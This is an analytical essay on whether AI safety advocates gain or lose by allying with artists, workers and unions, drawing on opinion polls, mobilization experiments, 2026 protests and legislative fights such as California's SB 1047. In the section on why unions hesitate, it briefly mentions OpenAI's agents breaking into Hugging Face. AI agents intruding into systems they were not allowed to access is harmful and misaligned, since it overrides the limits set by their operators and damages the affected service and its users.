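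The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has used the same format. In its *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that developers should not be allowed to build superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In an earlier survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Each sponsor got a result that suited it. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition and asked whether people agreed with one, while the AI Policy Institute wants standards and gave people an attractive description of them.

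Pollsters with no stake in the matter have mostly found that people want to slow AI down rather than stop it. CBS's September poll and Quinnipiac's both found this, and Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Politico's September poll asked people to choose between a pause and continuing to build, so those who wanted something in between had to pick one or neither.

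A demand to stop AI therefore loses most of its support when voters can choose safety rules instead. Politicians who oppose all regulation make a ban more appealing, while companies that accept strict standards could isolate those who still want a ban. Safety advocates who ask for tests and incident reports already hold a popular position. If they became known for an ally's demand to shut AI down, they could seem to share a view that only about a fifth to a third of people hold.

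Safety advocates would suffer that loss only if the public treated the ally's demand as the advocates' own. In experiments by Simpson's team, participants did not hold one group's radical agenda against another group, but those groups were not open allies. The polls also asked about temporary bans on future systems, not about boycotts of AI art. A rule that keeps AI pictures out of a convention's art show takes nothing away from most voters, so they may not mind it.

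### Data centers

Opinion on data centers depends just as much on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between allowing local data centers with no AI-specific rules and banning them, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the data centers came with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them.

The guardrails included safety and security rules and job protections such as worker retraining. The survey can't show which of these changed people's minds, and some voters may have cared more about jobs than safety. The institute also writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question whose only other option was a data center without guardrails, so they don't show how many people would rather have no local data center.

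Public support for data centers also depends on their effect on energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the center added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. A group that campaigns against a particular data center because it would raise bills may therefore have most of its neighbors on its side, but lose them if it insists on a ban after the company has agreed to cover the increase.

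### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

An anti-AI label could cost more if voters came to see it as belonging to one party. Battiston and colleagues studied why this had not happened by late 2024. Between October 10 and November 4 of that year, just before the American presidential election, they divided their participants in the United States, Germany and Italy at random into four groups. Three groups read a statement by a fictitious politician, and the fourth read nothing:

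- The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Everyone then answered policy questions and could choose one of three petitions with matching messages, or none. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

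The researchers conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this held for only two of the three statements. Willingness to sign a petition fell by 3 points among people who read the optimistic statement and by 3.5 among those who read the balanced one. The pessimistic statement, which warned of lost jobs, made people want more government action but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign.

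Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, which called for both protecting workers and promoting AI. Another 36% chose the pessimistic one, which called only for protecting workers, and 12% chose the optimistic one.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Warnings about jobs mostly affected optimists, and promises of growth mostly affected pessimists. A politician trying to rally one side would have gained little, which may help explain why parties had avoided the subject. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

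The fictitious politician had no party, and the statements concerned jobs rather than extinction. President Trump has since taken a side. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Part of this change probably came before Trump's attacks, since the comparison covers three years. Another September survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

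Democrats and Republicans still agree on many AI policies. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, before the president's campaign, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In late September, Labow still found similar shares of both parties giving high priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers. They differed more over limiting environmental harm. Workers may therefore be safer allies than climate campaigners for safety advocates who want conservative support, at least if the alliance sticks to jobs.

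### Outside the United States

An anti-AI reputation may be more of a burden in countries where people like AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. YouGov's American respondents also saw benefits, so positive feelings don't rule out worry about the future. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in the same Gallup study, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

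PauseAI and other international groups therefore can't assume that a slogan popular in Ohio will be popular everywhere. Where most people like AI, a joint campaign for consent, pay or safety tests would probably meet less resistance than one against AI itself.

### Sympathy for workers, distrust of executives

Americans sympathize with much of what artists and workers want. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Artists commonly demand clear labels on AI-made content that people could mistake for human work, and 77% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's February poll wanted them too. Support for these aims may not extend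 to every boycott or to insults aimed at people who use AI.

The public likes the industry much less. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Allying with AI executives may therefore hurt a safety advocate's reputation among ordinary voters more than allying with illustrators would.

Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same safety message, attributed to an artist in one group and to a union official, a scientist or an AI executive in the others. Nobody appears to have done so. Battiston's team changed the message but always attributed it to a politician, so they did not measure how much the messenger matters.

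### Researchers, company staff and officials

Safety advocates also need the respect of people who know AI well or can block their proposals. National polls include too few of them to show what they think. People who build AI for a living probably like it more than the average voter does, and have more to lose from a ban.

Some prominent AI researchers are willing to appear beside artists and workers. The Future of Life Institute lists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, among the endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Professors from Stanford and MIT signed too, as did SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. But Bengio and Russell were already well known for warning about AI, so their signatures don't show how the alliance looks to researchers who think those warnings are exaggerated. Those researchers are the ones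 an anti-technology reputation is most likely to put off.

Some staff at AI companies don't see a slowdown as an attack on technology either. Those who signed the open letter of July 2026 asked for limits on their own industry. But signing it didn't mean they supported artists' lawsuits against AI companies. An engineer could easily support a slowdown and still think that training on public pictures is fair. Nobody seems to have surveyed company staff on how an alliance with artists would affect their opinion of safety advocates.

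Officials who see AI mainly as a source of growth and an advantage over China are most likely to hold the anti-AI label against someone. Their view is unpopular. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored careful development and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% of Americans put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation (*Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, International Business Times, 2026). But voters don't decide whom the White House invites. If White House staff found even Amodei too strange to meet Trump, an advocate who arrived with people demanding a ban on AI would probably have a harder time getting in.

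## What reach and moral standing do artists and workers bring?

Supporters of an alliance think AI safety advocates worry too much about what officials think of them and too little about how few people they can bring to a protest. Artists and workers could bring many more, and they can describe harm that has already happened to them. Experiments and protests in 2026 give this argument some support. But artists and workers would also have to want the alliance, and some of them have reservations about safety advocates.

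### Too few to win alone

The AI safety movement is small. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) estimated that civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding, and found the groups split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* objects that almost no major safety organization has tried to build a coalition. When its writer last checked, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

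Unions are much bigger. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members and the American Federation of Teachers about 1.8 million. If one in a thousand of them came to a protest, nearly 2,000 people would be there.

Alexander McCoy, who led the left coalition of Humans First, argued to Transformer that safety advocates will stay weaker than the AI industry unless they join with groups that have power of their own. Advocates cannot match the industry's money, since one pro-AI political network, Leading the Future, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy also defended an old rule of left-wing organizing, putting the people most affected at the center, because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." Hollywood writers, for example, went without pay for months, partly over AI.

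People who have already been hurt may also be easier to believe. An illustrator can name the clients they lost, whereas a safety advocate asks people to trust a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Some people in the field recognize this problem. In a survey from about 2024, described by Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts named their community's biggest mistakes, and common answers included overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One respondent, the researcher Richard Ngo, said outsiders had trouble knowing how far to trust the field's stated motives. Another, Daniel Filan of METR, asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change.

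Artists don't have that history, but they do have incomes to protect, as critics can always point out. Nobody appears to have tested whether the public believes an artist's warning about AI more readily than a scientist's. The case for artists' moral standing therefore rests on common sense and on research into which harms make people act.

### What makes people act

Social Change Lab, which surveyed Britons about the motorway protests, set out to learn why many people worry about AI but few act. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding request, the lab proposed dividing people into groups that would read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. It would then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

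The lab registered its plan in advance and, in March 2026, ran the British trial in which extinction scored lowest. The results, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports them, include scores for four harms on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

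The essay's writer, a technology entrepreneur, doesn't explain how the lab built the index. The top score is exactly 100, so the researchers probably gave the most mobilizing harm 100 and measured the others against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent extinction, and the scores are better for ranking harms than for predicting turnout. The lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which might raise doubts about the result for environmental harm, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterward.

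The essay gives no score for creative work, but the closest match, job losses, scored about four times as high as extinction. Creative work might score higher than jobs in general, because many people regard unlicensed training as theft as well as a threat to employment. It might score lower if people think of artists as a small group with unusual jobs.

A harm that worries people may not move them to act. In a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI, people worried most about AI replacing human relationships and second most about jobs, yet damage to relationships scored only 38 in the trial. Other research by Social Change Lab, mentioned in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, which is different from making them willing to act.

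Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act against harm that was happening now, and on behalf of others they felt responsible for. Artists would bring plenty of anger to an alliance, and their losses are recent. But the lab randomly assigned harms, not emotions, so perhaps people who were already inclined to protest also got angry more easily.

By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is far more than the 3% or so who signed one in the experiment by Battiston's team, although the two studies recruited and asked people differently. The essay compares a march of about 300 people in London with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and concludes that extinction doesn't mobilize people. But some of that gap must come from signing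 a petition taking much less effort than marching.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), an earlier test, reached a similar conclusion about extinction. Among messages shown to 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk had the least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to imagine exponential change. They also think a story that moves people to act needs a victim to rescue, and a story about extinction has no particular victim. An artist or a laid-off worker could give the audience somebody to defend.

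Warnings about extinction might do better now than they did in the March trial, which nobody seems to have repeated. In *The anti-AI uprising is here*, Bright (2026) wrote in October that people had become more worried over the previous few weeks, after current and former Anthropic staff said AI might kill everyone. Bright, an author whose books were used as training data without payment, listed copyright, energy, jobs and extinction together as reasons for the coming backlash. For a writer like Bright, the two movements have already merged.

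### London and San Francisco

Two protests three weeks apart offer a rough comparison between marching with allies and marching mostly without them.

The London march on February 28 went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI's main partner, Pull the Plug, was only a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers, while Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including a discussion meeting afterward. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

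The march's official demand was only that the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that they would support a pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause that every other company joined.

The marchers had many other concerns. Transformer met three authors and illustrators of picture books, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician named Andy wanted the authorities to license legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it outright. Others talked about data centers and water. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, said, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

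Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, was unhappy with his first protest. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he called most of the speeches "frankly dumb". One speaker attacked monopolies, although no company has a monopoly on the best AI. Another complained that nuclear reactors would power data centers, which Hazelden didn't consider a bad thing. He liked the speech by PauseAI's global head, Maxime Fournes, but felt he had lent his presence to a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He said he might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organized jointly with a group he disliked.

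Another marcher had nearly the opposite complaint. The blog post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* objects to "AI hype" from the speakers. The writer thought they made the technology sound far more transformative than it is, considered doomer rhetoric the worst possible basis for a popular front, and had a low opinion of PauseAI. Two bloggers can't represent 300 people, but an alliance has to keep people like both of them, and a speech that pleased one would probably have annoyed the other.

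Pull the Plug clearly added to the crowd, though people disagree about how much. PauseAI UK's director wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. Someone who replied to Hazelden guessed, partly from online sign-ups, that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. With 300 marchers, PauseAI's share would be between 75 and 150. On either estimate, PauseAI's own turnout was larger than at its earlier protests, and Pull the Plug at least doubled the crowd. A full-time PauseAI volunteer, also replying to Hazelden, argued that the alliance had diluted the message only a little.

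On March 21, about 200 people joined a protest called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history and says earlier ones drew about 25 people. Transformer gave only a range for the turnout, from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, and described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white.

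Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand that people inside the companies could accept, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. He therefore asked each company to commit to a pause if all the others paused too. His main audience was Anthropic's employees. In 2025 he had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for two and a half weeks with a similar demand, and he believed that sympathetic Google employees had been crucial.

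The speeches in San Francisco focused more on extinction than those in London did. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said humanity had been sleepwalking toward suicide. Several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Understanding AI spoke to were there because they feared an AI takeover.

The San Francisco protest drew about eight times as many people as earlier American protests, without a large partner. Interest in AI safety protests was rising anyway, so it is hard to credit London's growth entirely to the alliance. However, Trazzi left out the details of how a pause would work, which helped people who disagreed about those details march together.

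Later protests suggest the same. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21 for a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds through central London. In *Let People Control AI*, its invitation to that march, Pull the Plug complained of copyright theft, mass misinformation, invasions of privacy and environmental damage, but not of any danger of extinction. After a summer and fall of alarming news, PauseAI apparently no longer needed an artist-friendly partner to draw a crowd.

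No union was among the named organizers of any of these protests. They show what small activist groups can do for each other, but they provide much less evidence of what would happen if a union asked its members to come.

### What the unions signed

Unions have so far given safety advocates their names more than their members' time. The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a coalition of religious, conservative, progressive and labor groups wrote it in several in-person workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The declaration's 33 principles, grouped under five headings, cover human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies.

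SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and a smaller group, the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, endorsed it. The list of organizations doesn't include the wider AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild or the American Federation of Musicians. Individual endorsers include the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Ed Newton-Rex, whose nonprofit, Fairly Trained, certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data.

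The principles satisfy safety advocates better than they satisfy artists:

| Demand | What the Declaration asks for |
|---|---|
| Consent for training on creative work | Only a right to remove personal data from training sets |
| Pay for the use of work | Nothing specific, though AI's benefits should be "shared broadly" |
| Labels on AI-made material | Clear labels wherever people could mistake it for human work |
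| Limits on replacing workers | Democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work |
| Safety tests | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health, and outside review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them |
| A halt to the most advanced AI | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

The Declaration's preamble objects to companies replacing people "as creators", and an actor might argue that a face or a voice is personal data. But the Declaration offers very little to a novelist whose books were used to train a chatbot. The coalition included people as different as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader, so perhaps its members could agree on control of AI more easily than on copyright. SAG-AFTRA had already supported a California AI safety bill in 2024, so endorsing the Declaration was not a sudden change.

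A union's signature puts its leadership on record. If SAG-AFTRA later opposed a ban on superintelligence, anyone could cite the Declaration it signed. The union also showed publicly that it was willing to appear beside PauseAI and ControlAI, which is useful to those groups because critics describe them as a cult.

The union's signature doesn't commit its 160,000 performers to anything. A member can use a chatbot every day, think the danger of extinction is nonsense and remain in good standing. The Declaration contains no promise to strike, march, give money or support a particular candidate. It doesn't change the union's contract, which still allows producers to use synthetic performers on certain conditions. Fewer than half of the members voted on that contract, which decides their pay, and far fewer would probably turn out for a list of principles about AI.

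*Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), a petition started in August, is meant to gather public support for the Declaration and become the largest public campaign on AI in history. The Future of Life Institute had also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which was running in five states by March. Even with that budget, the institute needs union stewards and local branches as allies because they can talk to people who already know them, which is hard to buy.

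### Why artists and workers hesitate

Artists and workers have reputations to lose too. A union that warned its members about human extinction could look gullible to people who believe AI companies encourage such talk because it makes their software seem powerful to customers and investors. In Politico's September poll, about a quarter of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing. This theory doesn't explain why people who have left these companies, or never worked for them, give the same warning. It has also become harder to believe that companies are making up dangerous abilities since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

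Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, told Understanding AI that Senator Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Merchant said many people in the labor movement see AI more as the latest kind of automation or surveillance than as something new. They want limits on how managers can use it now. A safety advocate who tells them AI is unlike any earlier machine may seem to be promoting the company's product.

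Others distrust effective altruism. A former Biden administration official quoted by Transformer said people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", even though conservatives attacked the movement as left-wing in 2026. Safety advocates and the left have also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the candidate Sanders had endorsed. That gives Allam's volunteers another reason to refuse a joint campaign.

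A more specific worry is that talk of extinction uses up people's limited attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers compared how much the groups worried about different dangers.

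In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were already much more worried about present harms. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. Illustrators therefore have little reason to fear that people who read about extinction will stop caring about copyright.

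The experiments can't show that the same is true of politicians, reporters and donors, whose time and money are more limited than a survey participant's capacity for worry. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence can't hold one on training data. Reading a few headlines, as participants did, is also different from seeing years of news coverage. These limits matter more to a union considering a joint campaign than to an ordinary reader, because unions compete for hearings and funding as well as sympathy.

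The finding favored both sides, but Hoes drew criticism for how she announced it online. She wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but calls that phrase obnoxious.

Artists and workers may also suspect that safety advocates want them only as recruits. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's director describes a strategy that treats job loss as important in its own right, but also as "a good stepping stone" toward facing the risk of extinction. John Sherman, the video producer whom the Center for AI Safety hired and dropped, talks about taking "side roads" to the destination. Both remarks are honest, and probably good tactics. But a translator who has just lost her biggest client cares about that loss for its own sake, and she may expect the advocates to leave once they get their pause.

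Safety groups can also alienate artists by using AI-generated images on their leaflets. An advocate who fears superintelligence can see an image generator as harmless and cheap, and price matters to a group like PauseAI UK, whose whole budget is about £100,000 a year. Refusing to use one might even confirm the accusation that safety advocates are against all AI. But an illustrator would see people who claim to be on her side using software trained on her colleagues' work when they could have hired one of those colleagues. The conventions that banned AI art in early 2026 did so because many artists felt strongly about it, so some potential allies would surely see the leaflets as hypocritical.

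A group may be blamed even for pictures it didn't make. Transformer found an AI-made illustration in coverage of the San Francisco protest. The illustration showed a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman with a megaphone and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The real crowd was smaller and carried odder signs, such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

Paying a human illustrator would be a cheap way to avoid the argument. If an illustration cost £300, PauseAI UK could commission ten a year for 3% of its budget. It would only have to say that it wanted to work with people who object to image generators, not that the generators endanger humanity. Some of its supporters might still complain. When the London marchers chanted "Stop the slop!", Hazelden stayed quiet because slop wasn't what he was worried about.

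## Do these alliances win over legislators?

A union's signature helps AI safety advocates most if it changes what a government does. Up to December 2026, artists and unions had done more to stop bills that safety advocates disliked than to pass bills the advocates wanted. The number of votes they changed is harder to determine, because many legislators who listen to unions or musicians had their own reasons to vote the same way.

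### Counting the votes an alliance adds

In an invented example, a chamber has 40 seats, a bill needs 21 votes to pass, and 19 members favor it. The bill's supporters then ally with artists and unions. Five more members, who have close ties to those groups, promise to vote yes. Two of the original 19 turn against the bill because they distrust unions, but it still passes with 22 votes.

Now suppose four of those five were already among the 19 who would have voted yes anyway. The alliance then gains only one vote and loses two, so the bill fails with 18.

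| Invented example | In favor at the start | New votes | Votes lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 (fails) |
| All five are new | 19 | 5 | 2 | 22 (passes) |
| Only one of the five is new | 19 | 1 | 2 | 18 (fails) |

The alliance has lost two legislators, so it must win over four new ones to pass the bill. But five friendly legislators would turn up at the press conference whether or not the allies had persuaded them, and the advocates could easily conclude that the allies had. Real legislators seldom say how they would have voted otherwise, so the best evidence is usually how close the vote was and what they had said before the allies arrived.

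### Hollywood and SB 1047

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was a sponsor. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters such as a severe cyberattack, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have held them liable for catastrophic harm.

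SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in September, asking him to sign the AI safety bill. The letter, quoted in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), mentioned deepfake pornography of actors and the theft of their likenesses, although the bill dealt with neither. The National Organization for Women, which has about 500,000 members, also sent a letter, and SEIU, a service workers' union with nearly two million members, supported the bill.

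On September 24, more than 125 people from film, television and music published their own letter. The signers included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Jane Fonda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). A person in touch with the celebrities said that one of the signers had written the letter, so apparently a safety group did not draft it. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* reports that SAG-AFTRA had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry.

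Some of these allies did not share the safety advocates' fears. The comedian Adam Conover said much of the talk about a robot uprising was marketing, but he recorded a video for the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks.

The letters came too late to change any legislator's vote. Both houses had passed the bill by the end of August, so only the governor was left to persuade. California Compute reports that the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, without help from film stars. That was 11 votes more than the bill needed in the 40-seat chamber.

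Newsom was an especially promising target for Hollywood. Several signers had helped him defeat a recall in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The signers reminded him in their letter, "We voted for you." Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on bills like this one depended on how persuasive the last caller was.

He vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

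- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.
- It took no account of where a system was in use. A large model would have to meet strict standards even for its most basic functions.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

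The first objection is a reason for a broader law, and the second is a reason for a more selective one. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention the actors or the unions.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto other than those he stated. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had all opposed the bill. About a week before the veto, Newsom said at a technology conference that AI was "a space where we dominate" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Hollywood's support for the bill did not outweigh that concern.

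The bill's opponents argued that it would drive companies out of California, help China and harm developers who share their models freely. They did not argue that actors or unions discredited it, though one industry group, Chamber of Progress, released an AI-generated rock song against the bill, which musicians may have taken as a taunt. Critics were harder on the safety advocates, pointing out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might profit from the bill. He gave up his stake that summer.

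### What the allies got

While Newsom was considering SB 1047, he was signing bills that artists had asked for. He went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two of them. One requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses their digital replicas, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. According to their contact, some of the celebrities who supported SB 1047 felt that Newsom had "played them" by making a show of signing the smaller bills before vetoing SB 1047.

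Another letter shows the split more clearly. In a September 19 letter published by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), groups asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. Newsom signed AB 2013, then vetoed SB 1047 the next day.

Any alliance whose members want different things runs this risk, because a politician can satisfy the partner whose demands are easier to meet and still disappoint the other. The actors kept their gains and had no obvious reason to punish Newsom, while the safety advocates lost their main bill. SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have traded one bill for the other, since its leaders signed the celebrities' letter a week after Newsom visited.

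California got a frontier AI safety law a year later, when Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's rules on liability for catastrophes and shutting models down. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) groups all three as transparency laws.

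There is little evidence that the creative industry played a part in SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a panel of academics to recommend an evidence-based approach. It included Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53. The supporters of SB 53 whom StateScoop named were groups that campaign on privacy and technology, such as the Center for Digital Democracy. The fuss over SB 1047, to which Hollywood contributed, may have made Newsom want a bill he could sign. But SB 53 probably passed mainly because it required much less of AI companies than SB 1047 did.

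### Musicians and the 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Blocking state laws with a federal rule is called preemption. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill may contain, so the Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal funding. States would have had to comply to receive funds from a federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

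Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a local reason to object to a moratorium. Nashville is the center of the country music business, and in 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The moratorium might have made that law unenforceable.

In late June she initially agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, that cut the moratorium to five years. It also exempted state laws protecting children, and laws protecting people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. A day later she withdrew her support, saying the provision could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

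That result greatly exaggerates how many senators anyone had persuaded. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and he had surely not changed his mind overnight. Once the moratorium was going to fail, Republicans had little to gain by defending it. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted it gone, only four Republicans were needed to remove it, and both Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had objected to it.

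Blackburn's vote may therefore not have been decisive, but her compromise could have been, because it let hesitant Republicans support the moratorium while claiming to protect children and singers. They lost that justification when she abandoned the compromise.

Creators were one of three groups Blackburn named, and she named children first. Leicht credits broad popular opposition for the result. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked for the moratorium to be removed, which must have mattered to senators from their states. Nobody can separate the musicians' influence from these other pressures. Sympathy for performers also did not determine how senators voted, since Thom Tillis, the only one who voted to keep the moratorium, had sponsored a bill with Blackburn to protect performers from unauthorized digital copies.

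Safety advocates benefited from the result because it left states free to pass laws such as SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. But they had not needed an alliance with musicians to get it, because Nashville's music business had won Blackburn's attention long before, for its own reasons. The moratorium's supporters mostly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China, and did not make an issue of who their opponents were.

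### Preemption returns

The victory in the Senate did not bind the president. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that he did this even though Congress had opposed a moratorium almost unanimously.

The next attempt in Congress met organized opposition from labor. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

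In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union echoed the AFL-CIO, giving the bill a "hard no" and calling it a giveaway to the AI industry. The Communications Workers of America, the Future of Music Coalition and Folk Alliance International were among the signers of a joint letter published by Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising. Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, said the draft had received "intense" pushback from civil rights, labor and AI safety groups, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

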